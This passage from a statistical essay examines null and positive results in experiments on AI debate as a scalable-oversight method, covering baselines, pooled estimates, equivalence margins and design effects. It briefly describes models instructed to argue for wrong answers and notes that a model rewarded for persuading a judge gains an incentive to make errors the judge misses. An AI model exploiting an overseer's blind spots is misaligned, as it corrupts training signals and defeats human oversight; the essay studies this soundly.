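Researchers in other fields also often describe a non-significant difference as no difference. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed at least one non-significant result, published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of such articles (interval 76% to 85%) treated non-significance as the absence of an effect. Only about 5% explicitly discussed the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it.

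The 81% figure depends on strict coding, which counts past-tense statements such as "there was no difference between the groups", though an author might mean only to describe the sample. The figure is 58% when it includes only claims about people in general. Two coders working separately agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misinterpretation, and the two lead authors settled the disagreements. The coders also chose the statement from each article that seemed most revealing, which was often the mistaken one. The figure therefore describes how many articles contained the error, and the share of individual null results that researchers misread could be much lower.

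The coders generally accepted statements that researchers "did not find" an effect, because this wording leaves open the possibility that one exists. The wording about GPT-4 in the introduction by Michael and colleagues might have passed by that standard. It is still less informative than an interval, because it does not show how large a difference the study could have missed.

Murphy and colleagues had expected the error to become less common over time but found no significant changes. The odds of making it in 2021 were 0.78 times the odds in 2009, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28. The error could have become considerably rarer or somewhat more common, so this null result does not show that practice stayed the same. None of the articles stated the smallest effect that would have mattered, so none provided the margin needed to test its claim.

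Fitzgerald collected 279 claims of little or no effect from the abstracts of articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. About 73% of the claims had no qualification, such as a mention of statistical significance or the size of the estimate. He could reproduce the estimates behind 135 of the claims, and he applied equivalence tests to them with margins he considered lenient. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed the tests, depending on how he measured and averaged the effects.

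A failed test shows that the economists' data could not exclude effects larger than the margin. It doesn't show that the economists were wrong, since many of the true effects may be negligible, and imprecise estimates caused more of the failures than large ones did. The 62 researchers he surveyed gave a median prediction of a 35% to 38% failure rate, although they considered only about 11% to 13% acceptable.

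One of Fitzgerald's margins was 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome. When judges are right about 80% of the time, the standard deviation of a single judgment is about 40 points, so the margin is about 8 points of accuracy. The GPT-4 comparison would narrowly fail to rule out a gain of that size and would clearly fail to rule out a loss of that size.

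## Whether the null and positive studies compared the same things

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the results of the early human experiments as mixed, with failures in 2022 and success in 2023 only when the debaters were people. On this reading, the experiments give conflicting evidence on whether debate works.

Two studies can disagree only if they estimate the same quantity. The 2022 experiments measured what written arguments add to quotations, while the 2023 experiment compared debate with consultancy. Debate could therefore work better than consultancy even if written arguments add nothing to quotations.

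### What each study compared

The table sorts the human-judge results by comparison condition. Differences are in percentage points.

| Judges had | Comparison judges had | Study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, snippets and arguments | Story and snippets | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | −2 to −3 |
| Story, snippets and arguments | Story and snippets | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | −2 to −3 |
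| Two arguments, then a conversation with the model | The conversation alone | Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | +4 |
| Debate | Consultancy | Michael and colleagues, human experts | +10 |
| Debate | Consultancy | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2 |
| Debate | Consultancy | Khan and colleagues | +10 |
| Debate | Consultancy | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | +10 |
| Debate | Consultancy | Carro and colleagues, three debate groups | +10 |
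| Debate | The question and answers only | Khan and colleagues | +28 |
| Debate | Their own answers beforehand | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | +7 |
| Debate | Their own answers beforehand | Carro and colleagues, three debate groups | +10 |

The results mostly vary with the comparison condition. In both 2022 studies, judges did no better with arguments and snippets than with snippets alone. Debate beat consultancy by about 10 points in every experiment except the one with GPT-4 in 2023.

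One of the positive studies contains a version of the 2022 comparison. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates while seeing only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, because the arguments gave the side defending the wrong answer more ways to persuade. The judge was a model, but the result agrees with the 2022 nulls. Human judges in the same project seem to have judged similarly, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

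### A consultant who helped on average

For their main human experiment, which began in December 2023, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges. They chose those who tended to agree with the others and explained their answers well. They did not select on accuracy, because a real supervisor would have no answer key. Each judge received 47 questions about different stories. The protocol was either debate or consultancy, and judges either read a finished transcript or asked questions between rounds.

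The judges got 161 of their 953 judgments wrong, with error rates of 12% in debate and 22% in consultancy. These rates imply that about half the judgments came from each protocol. If the judgments were independent, debate's 10-point gain in accuracy has a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. The researchers rotated questions between conditions, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out, but the same 21 people made all the judgments. Doubling the variance to allow for this widens the interval to about 3 to 17 points.

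Debate's advantage was significant both for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and for interactive sessions (p = 0.048). With about 238 judgments in each of the four conditions, an ordinary test of two proportions would give these p-values for gains of roughly 11 and 6.5 percentage points. The gap between these gains is only about one standard error, so the data do not establish that debate's advantage is smaller in interactive sessions, as it would be if questioning a consultant made consultancy a stronger competitor.

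The 60% accuracy without help came from a separate run with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. The 28-point gain therefore comes from comparing different questions as well as different conditions. If question difficulty had a standard deviation of 25 points, using only 24 questions would give a margin of error of about 11 points. Even then, debate would have added more than 15 points.

Consultancy also helped these judges, but debate helped them by 10 points more than consultancy did. Khan and colleagues read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater on the right side chose poor quotations.

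### A consultant who helped and misled equally

The other large experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found almost the same gap between protocols, but consultancy did not help its judges. The experiment used 121 claims about COVID-19, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

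The researchers kept 448 sessions of each protocol and recorded the judges' answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Final advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

The overall advantage of 10.1 points was significant (p < 0.01), with an interval from about 4 to 16 if sessions were independent. It has three parts: judges improved by 6.9 points during debates, lost 1.4 points during consultancies, and started 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions. About two thirds of the advantage therefore came from debate improving judges' answers.

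The caption of the paper's main chart gives p < 0.01 for the small loss under consultancy as well, but the published percentages do not support this. They imply that judges went from wrong to right in 79 consultancies and from right to wrong in 85 (p ≈ 0.64 on McNemar's test). In debates the corresponding numbers were 74 and 43 (p ≈ 0.004).

Average accuracy changed little under consultancy because two large, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one.

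The experiment also has a flaw that the sample size does not fix. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were a selected group with more practice. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but careful readers may gain more from any set of arguments. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

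### How the baseline can produce a null

Debate improved accuracy by 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. But its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and a non-significant 5 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). The advantages differed only because consultancy, the baseline, lowered accuracy for mainstream judges and raised it for sceptics.

This difference in significance does not show that debate works only for people with mainstream views. The interval for the other group's 4.7-point advantage runs from about −4 to +14, and Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' advantages (p = 0.13).

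The baseline also changes how much data a study needs. With the accuracies in the table, detecting the 15-point advantage with 80% power would take about 150 independent sessions of each protocol, and detecting the 5-point advantage would take about 1,600. The study had between 216 and 232 in each group, which was plenty to detect the 15-point advantage but far too few to detect the 5-point one. A study can therefore miss a real benefit if its baseline is helpful, or easily detect a modest benefit if its baseline is misleading.

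This bears on the null result for arguments in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. Their comparison group could talk with a model that was right on three questions out of four, which is a much more helpful baseline than ordinary consultancy. The COVID-19 figures give an idea of how much this matters. If a consultant is right on a share *q* of the claims, and judges respond to right and wrong consultants as they did in that study, then

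accuracy with the consultant = *q* × 84% + (1 − *q*) × 37%

With *q* at 50%, this gives about 61% for consultancy, and debate is 9 or 10 points ahead. With *q* at 70%, consultancy equals debate's 70%. With *q* at 75%, consultancy is about 2 points ahead. Only the consultant's reliability differs between these cases.

This calculation is rough. Judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them on most claims and hurt them on the rest. A model that chooses its own answer also tends to be wrong on harder questions, where debate might do worse too. Still, the calculation shows that debate can beat a random consultant by 10 points and lose to an ordinary AI assistant.

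### Direct answers and open consultancy

Kenton and colleagues tested debate against harder baselines, using AI models as judges. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. They consider this encouraging but think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

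The next baseline was a judge answering directly, with no help. On tasks about an article that the judge could not see, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article was better still. The judges in the 2022 experiments also had the text, so they started from a baseline that debate did not beat even in this much larger set of experiments. (Those judges were short of time, however, and AI judges are not.)

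On mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037), but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not (p = 0.1). On the same questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering directly. Kenton and colleagues describe the advantage for judges weaker than the debaters as small or absent.

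They also compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. In open consultancy, the model's own answer was right on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the text questions without an article and 71% of the questions with images. On the article questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

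Debate would therefore look worse on average accuracy here. But when the model's own answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate, though they also rejected more of its right answers. Which protocol is better depends on whether missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer, and average accuracy weights the two equally. For someone using judges' decisions to train a model, an unnoticed error may be worse, because training would then reward it.

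### The case against consultancy as a benchmark

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating random consultancy shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this result worthwhile, but it does not help anyone choose the best protocol.

They object to judge accuracy as a measure for a different reason. If a model chose its own answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would score well because current models are usually right, even though this amounts to no oversight. A protocol could then show a null result or a loss against blind trust and still be the only one of the two that protects the judge from a dishonest model.

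Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(belief in a model defending the right answer) − log(belief in a model defending the wrong answer)

If a judge gives the truthful model a probability of 0.8 and the lying model 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A larger value means that honesty pays better. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored highest and consultancy scored below a judge with no help. (That test used a related score that avoids infinite values.)

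The COVID-19 data allow a rough version of this calculation for human judges, using the share who sided with a model in place of their stated probabilities. Consultants persuaded 84% of judges when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference of 0.29 in natural logs. In debate, 70% of judges sided with the right answer and 30% with the wrong one, a difference of 0.85. The judges' first answers, before any help, give about 0.50. The ranking is the same as in the test with an AI judge.

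This supports the criticism of consultancy as a baseline, since by this measure it was worse than nothing. The gain over consultancy is still meaningful, because judges in the same study also improved on their own first answers during debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on models imitating honest and dishonest behaviour when told to, and that a model actually trying to deceive might behave differently.

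### What more persuasive models would change

Debate's expected advantage over consultancy depends on how persuasive the expert is. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated highest. As this selection became stronger, an AI judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Human judges were less accurate in debates between weaker models (Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5) than in debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, though the questions differed. The weaker consultants were also less persuasive.

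Kenton and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect. Stronger debaters raised accuracy on tasks with a hidden article but made little difference on other tasks. It is therefore uncertain how much the far stronger models of 2026 would improve debate.

The effect on random consultancy is easier to predict. A consultant who always persuaded the judge would bring accuracy down to 50%. If accuracy in debates stayed at 88%, debate's advantage would grow from 10 points to 38 without any improvement in debate. Future studies may find large, highly significant gains over this baseline with small samples, mostly because the baseline has got worse.

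Open consultancy would change in the opposite direction. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 95%, and debate can add at most 5 points. The same debates could therefore produce a large gain in one study and a null result in another, and the difference between those findings would grow as models improved.

Carro and colleagues' study with Claude Opus 4.5 is the only human experiment here that used a much more recent model. Its estimate is too imprecise to show whether persuasion has changed debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges in that study gained nothing on average from consultancy, whereas judges who questioned GPT-4-Turbo about stories gained about 18 points. The topics and materials differed too much to attribute that contrast to the model.

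### Which results can be pooled

The comparisons between debate and random consultancy all test the same two protocols, so they are similar enough to combine. The table gives each estimate with an interval calculated as if judgments were independent. The last row combines the estimates, weighting each by 1/SE² so that more precise studies count for more.

| Experiment | Gain over consultancy | 95% interval |
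|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | +10.5 | 0 to 21 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2.1 | −15 to +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | +10 | 5 to 15 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | +10.1 | 4 to 16 |
| Carro and colleagues | +10 | −2 to +22 |
| Combined | +9.3 | 6 to 13 |

If reusing judges and questions doubled the variance in every study, the combined interval would run from about 5 to 14 points, which still excludes zero. The two largest studies account for three quarters of the weight, so the selection of judges in the COVID-19 experiment could have raised the combined estimate.

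The five results differ no more than would be expected by chance (p ≈ 0.5). Even the null result with GPT-4 is compatible with a true gain of 9 points. It looks low next to the other four (p ≈ 0.07), plausibly because GPT-4 debated poorly, but that test was chosen after seeing which result was lowest. Counting this experiment as evidence against the others would be a mistake.

Combining the before-and-after gains from the COVID-19 experiment and Carro and colleagues' study gives an average of about 8 points, with an interval from 5 to 12. Extra time to think is unlikely to explain these gains, because judges in both studies also answered before and after a consultancy, and their accuracy did not rise.

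The two 2022 studies belong together because both added arguments to snippets while the judge could search the story. Averaging them with the consultancy comparisons would give a number between −3 and +10 that doesn't correspond to any protocol someone could choose. Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues has to be considered separately because no other human experiment here adds two arguments to a conversation with a model that is usually right. Only repeating that comparison can narrow its interval of −2 to +10.

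## How small an accuracy gain is worth detecting

Whether an interval of −2 to +10 points supports a claim of "no effect" depends on how large a gain must be to matter. The *smallest effect worth detecting*, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest, is the smallest accuracy gain that would change a decision about a protocol. It serves as the margin in an equivalence test.

Debate research has no standard for the smallest accuracy gain that matters. Recchia and colleagues planned their two studies to detect effects of about 4 and 8 points, but a detectable gain may still be too small to matter.

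Psychologists rarely justify their margins either. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review in which only 23 of 122 studies that used equivalence tests justified the margin. In their own review of tests for whether an effect exceeds some minimum, they found 60 different minimums. Researchers gave no justification for 17 and took another 15 from effects observed in earlier studies.

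### Copying an earlier result

Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against using earlier results to set the smallest gain worth detecting, because those results don't establish how large an effect must be to matter. Several experiments found that debate beat consultancy by about 10 points, but a gain of 4 points might still be well worth having.

The earlier estimate may also be exaggerated, in which case a margin based on it would be too large and would make a null result look more informative than it is. The 2023 data for GPT-4 rule out a gain of 10 points but not a gain of 5, so with a margin of 10 they would count as evidence against any worthwhile gain.

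*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a method for replications that Uri Simonsohn called "small telescopes", which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. That margin is about 8 points for the 2023 comparison of human debate with human consultancy, and just under 4 for the human experiment by Khan and colleagues. Both studies found a gain of about 10 points, but the margin is smaller for the second because Khan and colleagues collected more judgments. The method is useful for checking whether a replication undermines the original claim, but a company can't use it to decide which gain would justify a new protocol, because the value of a correct judgment doesn't depend on how much data the original researchers collected.

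Sometimes the margin can be derived from a theory. The same chapter describes a study that found women's facial skin became slightly redder during the fertile part of their cycle. The hypothesis was that redness attracts men, but the change was too small for men to see, so the result counted against the hypothesis even though the change was real. The theory behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. This implies that debate should help, but not by how many points, so it doesn't give us a margin.

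### Counting the errors that remain

A gain can also be expressed as a share of the improvement that was possible:

share of the gap closed = accuracy gain / (ceiling − accuracy without the new protocol)

In the 2023 study, judges scored 74% with human consultants, 18.5 points below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. A 5-point gain would have closed 27% of that gap, and the observed 10-point gain closed 54%.

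The ceiling on judge accuracy is uncertain. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' study rated 10% of the official answers as ambiguous and 3% as wrong. Counting each ambiguous answer as half right gives a ceiling of about 92%. But debaters may have been able to guess the official answer even when they disagreed with it, in which case judges could have scored higher. If the ceiling were 100%, a gain of 5 points would have closed only 19% of the gap.

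Setting the ceiling at 100% gives the share of errors removed, which is easier to calculate because you don't have to estimate how many questions are flawed.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 5 | 13% |
| 74% | 84% | 10 | 38% |
| 80% | 85% | 5 | 25% |
| 95% | 97% | 2 | 40% |

A rise from 95% to 97% removes a slightly larger share of the errors than a rise from 74% to 84%. Someone who wants a protocol to remove a quarter of the errors should therefore set the margin at 6.5 points when judges start at 74%, 5 points when they start at 80%, and 1.25 points when they start at 95%. A fixed margin of 5 points would require removing only about 19% of the errors when judges start at 74%, but all of them when judges start at 95%.

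Expressing gains as shares of the judge's shortfall from a perfect score doesn't make every result comparable, though. Elasky and colleagues measured how well AI judges sorted right answers from wrong ones using macro-F1, which weights the two kinds of answer equally and is 100 for a perfect judge. On programming problems, debate raised one judge's score from 69 to 83. A stronger judge already scored 81 with consultancy, and debate raised its score to only 84. The stronger judge had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain its smaller gain, because debate removed only about 17% of its shortfall, compared with 46% of the first judge's.

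### What the gain has to pay for

If the cost of a mistake is known, a cost-benefit calculation gives the margin directly. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* uses the example of a programme to reduce eye irritation that costs $20 per person a year. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of irritation, the programme has to prevent at least half a day a year. For debate, the equivalent formula is

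smallest worthwhile gain = extra cost per judgment / cost of a wrong judgment

Suppose debate adds $10 of expert and judge time to each judgment. If a wrong judgment costs $200, debate has to raise accuracy by 5 percentage points to break even. If a wrong judgment costs $1,000, a gain of 1 point is enough.

Debate might take less of judges' time than consultancy. Michael and colleagues report that human debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of their average numbers of rounds. But debaters wrote about 1,320 characters per round, compared with 1,000 for consultants. Multiplying the averages suggests that judges read only about 11% less text in a debate.

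Debate also needs a second expert. If the experts are people, the second one could easily cost more than the judge time saved. If they are AI systems, the judge's time is likely to be the larger expense, so a shorter protocol could be cheaper overall. If debate saved $10 per judgment and a mistake cost $200, debate would be worth using unless it lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. A null result for accuracy would then support using debate, if the interval excluded a loss that large. The GPT-4 debates of 2023 offered no such saving, because by the same calculation judges read about 16% more text in them than in the consultancies.

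The money for debate could instead pay for three people to judge each question after separate consultancies, with the majority deciding. Accuracy would rise from 74% to about 83% if their mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. Judges in the 2023 study were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer, which implies they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. If all three judges heard the same side, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. Debate's 84% is therefore 1 to 4 points better than three judges, compared with 10 points better than one. A company that could afford three judges should care about the smaller advantage.

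Elasky and colleagues checked whether expanding consultancy could replace debate for their AI judges. A second, independent consultant made no significant difference for one pair of models and worsened the judge's score by 5.6 points for another. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' performance, so on tasks like these, rebuttals would need a benefit other than accuracy to be worth including.

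### More accurate labels for training

Debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems on judges' verdicts, so the most relevant margin would be the smallest gain in label accuracy that produces a noticeably better model. The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues is a start toward finding that margin, because it treats debate as a way of producing rewards. One model answers a question and defends its answer, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. All the judges are models, so the results may not hold for people.

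In the three pairs of models where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, and left the share of right answers they rejected about the same. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal consider accepting fewer wrong answers more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because rejecting a right answer mostly just withholds a reward the model deserved.

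A hypothetical example shows how much the type of error can matter. A model is right on 70% of questions, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 81%, and 16% of the answers that earn a reward are wrong. There are two ways to raise accuracy to 84%:

- If the judge accepts only 30% of wrong answers, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls to 12.5%.
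- If the judge instead accepts 94% of right answers, that share falls only to about 15.4%.

The accuracy gain is 3 points in both cases, but the first removes much more of the misleading reward. For training, a margin for wrong answers accepted would make more sense than one for overall accuracy.

Nobody trained a model on these labels, so the study does not show how much they would improve one. Elasky and colleagues warn that better labels do not guarantee that a model trained on them will improve or remain robust. They also cite a 2025 sketch of a debate-based safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), which needs further assumptions about how training converges and whether models explore enough.

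Average accuracy may also be a poor guide because training changes the answers that judges see. A model rewarded for persuading the judge has an incentive to make mistakes the judge misses. A protocol that removed 5 points of random error might therefore help less than one that removed 2 points of error that a model could learn to exploit. Researchers could test this by training one model on labels from debate and another on labels from consultancy, then comparing how often each gives a wrong answer. The comparison would show how much a point of label accuracy reduces a model's errors, at least for that training method.

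### Letting the sample size decide

Researchers who can't justify a margin in any of these ways sometimes use the smallest effect they could reliably detect with their sample. For the 2023 GPT-4 comparison, the smallest true gain with an 80% chance of reaching significance is about 18 points. With that margin, the study would have shown that debate and consultancy were equivalent.

The reasoning is circular because the margin is supposed to show whether the sample was large enough, but here the sample size determines the margin. A smaller sample widens the margin, which leaves researchers less to rule out. With a quarter as many judgments, the margin would have been 36 points, which is more than judges could possibly have gained.

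The same problem can arise before a study begins. Beribisky, Alter and Cribbie (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Mess*, examined 443 power calculations from psychology journals and found that researchers rarely based them on the smallest effect that would matter. They warn that researchers who find the required sample too large may adjust the effect size until the sample is affordable, so that the calculation appears to justify a sample size the budget had already set.

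A limited budget is still a legitimate reason for a small sample. Lakens's textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* recommends that researchers in this position say that their budget limited the sample, report how wide their interval will be, and explain how such an uncertain estimate would be useful. But a limited budget is no reason to think that a gain of 17 points is unimportant.

Elasky and colleagues partly avoid the problem in their two null results. They acknowledge that the results are not formally equivalent to zero, and read them as ruling out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, a range based on what their samples could detect with 80% power. The upper limits of the confidence intervals, +3.7 and +3.1 points on the macro-F1 scale, are a more direct basis for ruling out gains, and readers can compare them with whatever margin suits their purpose.

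### Small gains over many judgments

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the margin. For someone who needs a million labels, an extra 2 percentage points of accuracy prevents 20,000 mistakes, which could be worth far more than the protocol costs. Riesthuis and Cribbie similarly argue that an effect considered small by conventional benchmarks can be important in some settings.

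Someone who wants to rely on a protocol as a safeguard may consider the same gain worthless. If a project depends on ten independent judgments all being correct, judges with 84% accuracy will get all ten right only 17% of the time. Raising accuracy to 86% increases that to 22%, which is still far too low for a safeguard. The forum reader who thought that a rise from 74% to 84% was too small to be promising may have had a standard like this in mind.

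That standard concerns final accuracy, not the size of the gain. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99% is also a gain of 2 points, but it increases the chance that ten judgments are all correct from 74% to 90%. So someone who needs a reliable safeguard should state the accuracy the protocol must reach, then calculate the gain needed from the current baseline.

The disagreement partly depends on whether mistakes average out. Scattered errors in training labels may do little harm if most of the labels are right, but approving one dangerous system could do harm that thousands of correct decisions would not undo. Small gains are also less worth detecting if models learn to look for the judge's remaining mistakes, because a gain measured before training might not last.

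### One interval, two decisions

Suppose a study compares debate with an existing protocol and finds an accuracy gain of 1 point, with a 90% interval from −2 to +4. The difference is not significant, and two organisations want to know whether to keep considering debate.

The first is a safety team that hopes to replace specialist reviewers with non-experts who judge debates. The team has calculated that the non-experts would need to become at least 10 points more accurate. The interval excludes a gain that large, so the null result is enough for the team to reject this form of debate without paying for a larger study.

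The second is a company that labels a million answers a month. Debate would cost it an extra $2 per answer, and each wrong label costs it $100, so debate has to improve accuracy by 2 points to break even. At the upper end of the interval, switching would save the company $2 million a month after costs, and at the lower end it would lose $4 million. The best estimate is a loss of $1 million, so the company should keep its current protocol for now, but it can't conclude that debate offers no worthwhile gain.

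The company also has to decide whether to collect more data. *Sample Size Justification* calls the value of additional information notoriously difficult to calculate, but it can be calculated in this simple example. If every gain was equally plausible before the study, the probability that the true gain exceeds 2 points is now about 29%. If the company knew the true gain, it could switch only when the gain exceeded 2 points. That knowledge would be worth about $330,000 a month on average, or $4 million over a year of labelling. A larger study would be worth somewhat less because it would still leave some uncertainty.

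## How many judges and questions a claim of no effect needs

Extra judgments narrow an interval only if they add new information. Twenty people who each judge fifty debates provide less information than a thousand people who each judge one, because each judge tends to have the same strengths and make the same mistakes from one debate to the next.

### Why a thousand judgments can be worth three hundred

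Judges differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty, so two judgments that share a judge or a question are more alike than two that share neither. The gain from a protocol can also vary by judge and by question. A rebuttal may help one judge and confuse another, and a debate may settle a question that depends on a single quotation but not one about a story's tone.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance of an estimate. If each judge gives m judgments, then

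design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between judges. If all judges are equally good, r is zero, and having each judge answer several questions loses no precision.

Suppose 20 judges give 50 judgments each and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 judgments are worth about 290 independent ones. If accuracy is 80%, its margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 4.6. A correlation of 0.05 isn't extreme, since at that accuracy it means that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

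Further judgments from the same 20 people would help little, because the effective number of judgments from 20 people can't exceed 20/0.05 = 400. Recruiting more people works better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 51 judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each. With the same r, their 448 judgments are equivalent to about 320 independent ones, which is more than the thousand judgments from 20 people are equivalent to.

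Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each participant only one debate or consultancy. Their published interval for the difference between the two debate groups, −15.0 to +13.3 points, is close to what the formula for independent judgments gives (−15.2 to +13.6). But judges get no practice this way, and researchers have to recruit and instruct a new person for every judgment.

### When each judge uses both protocols

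The formula above applies when different people judge each protocol. If each judge uses both protocols, researchers can compare each judge's performance across the two. Differences in judges' average performance then drop out of the standard error, but differences in how judges respond to the protocol remain (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*).

For debate, a judge who is good at everything no longer distorts the comparison, but a judge who gains unusually much from debate still does. If the same questions also appear under both protocols, the standard error is roughly

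SE² = s_J²/J + s_Q²/Q + 2p(1 − p)/n

J is the number of judges, and s_J is the standard deviation of the true gain between them. Q and s_Q are the equivalents for questions, p is accuracy and n is the number of judgments in each arm. (The last term slightly overstates the noise, because it includes the differences in skill and difficulty that cancel out.)

Collecting more judgments shrinks only the last term. If the true gains of the 13 judges in the two-turn study had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error could not have fallen below 10/√13 = 2.8 points, however many questions they answered.

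This penalty applies only to claims about judges in general. A company that will always use the same 20 people as judges needs to know their average gain, not whether 20 others would have gained less. But published papers rarely limit their conclusions to the people who took part, and anyone who wants to use a protocol with new staff needs the wider interval.

### Questions are a sample too

Researchers usually remember that their participants are a sample, but often forget that their questions are a sample too. Judd and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which the researcher averages each participant's results over a list of words. This analysis ignores that other words might have given a different result. They warn that it produces far too many false positives when the conclusion is meant to cover words in general.

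*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging. Most researchers would object to a study that compared five people in one condition with five in another, yet many make essentially the same mistake by presenting too few pictures or sounds.

Having few questions also limits power, no matter how many judges there are. Suppose debate adds 10 points on average, but the true gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 24 questions, the standard error is at least 4.1 points, so the chance of a significant result is at most about 69%.

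Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims on only ten topics. They allowed for this in one interval by resampling whole topics instead of individual judgments. Judges who answered about a related claim after a debate were right 58% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%. The formula for independent judgments gives 48% to 69%, so allowing for topics did not widen the interval. This is only slightly reassuring, because ten topics are too few to measure how much topics differ, and intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow.

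Human debaters are a sample too, so a protocol might look useless because a few of them were poor at defending true answers. With AI debaters, every session may use the same model, in which case adding sessions can't show how a different model would do.

### What differences between judges do to the 2023 results

Michael and colleagues checked their results with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that separates average effects from variation between people. It gives each judge a general skill level and a separate adjustment for each protocol. Human debate still beat human consultancy, with p = 0.0487 instead of 0.04.

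When the model's log-odds estimates are converted to accuracy, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies. The p-value implies an interval for the gain from debate of just above zero to about 26 percentage points.

The model also estimates how much judges vary in accuracy, and this variation differs greatly between groups. In consultancies with GPT-4, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right only 52% of the time, little better than guessing. A judge one standard deviation above average would be right 97% of the time, apparently from being good at catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie.

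The next table shows design effects calculated from the published variances, assuming that all 19 participants judged equally often in each group. If fewer people judged, the design effects would be larger.

| Experts and protocol | Variance between judges, in log-odds | Intraclass correlation | Judgments per judge | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 0.2 | 0.03 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
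| People, consultancy | 0.5 | 0.09 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, debate | 0.8 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 3.0 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

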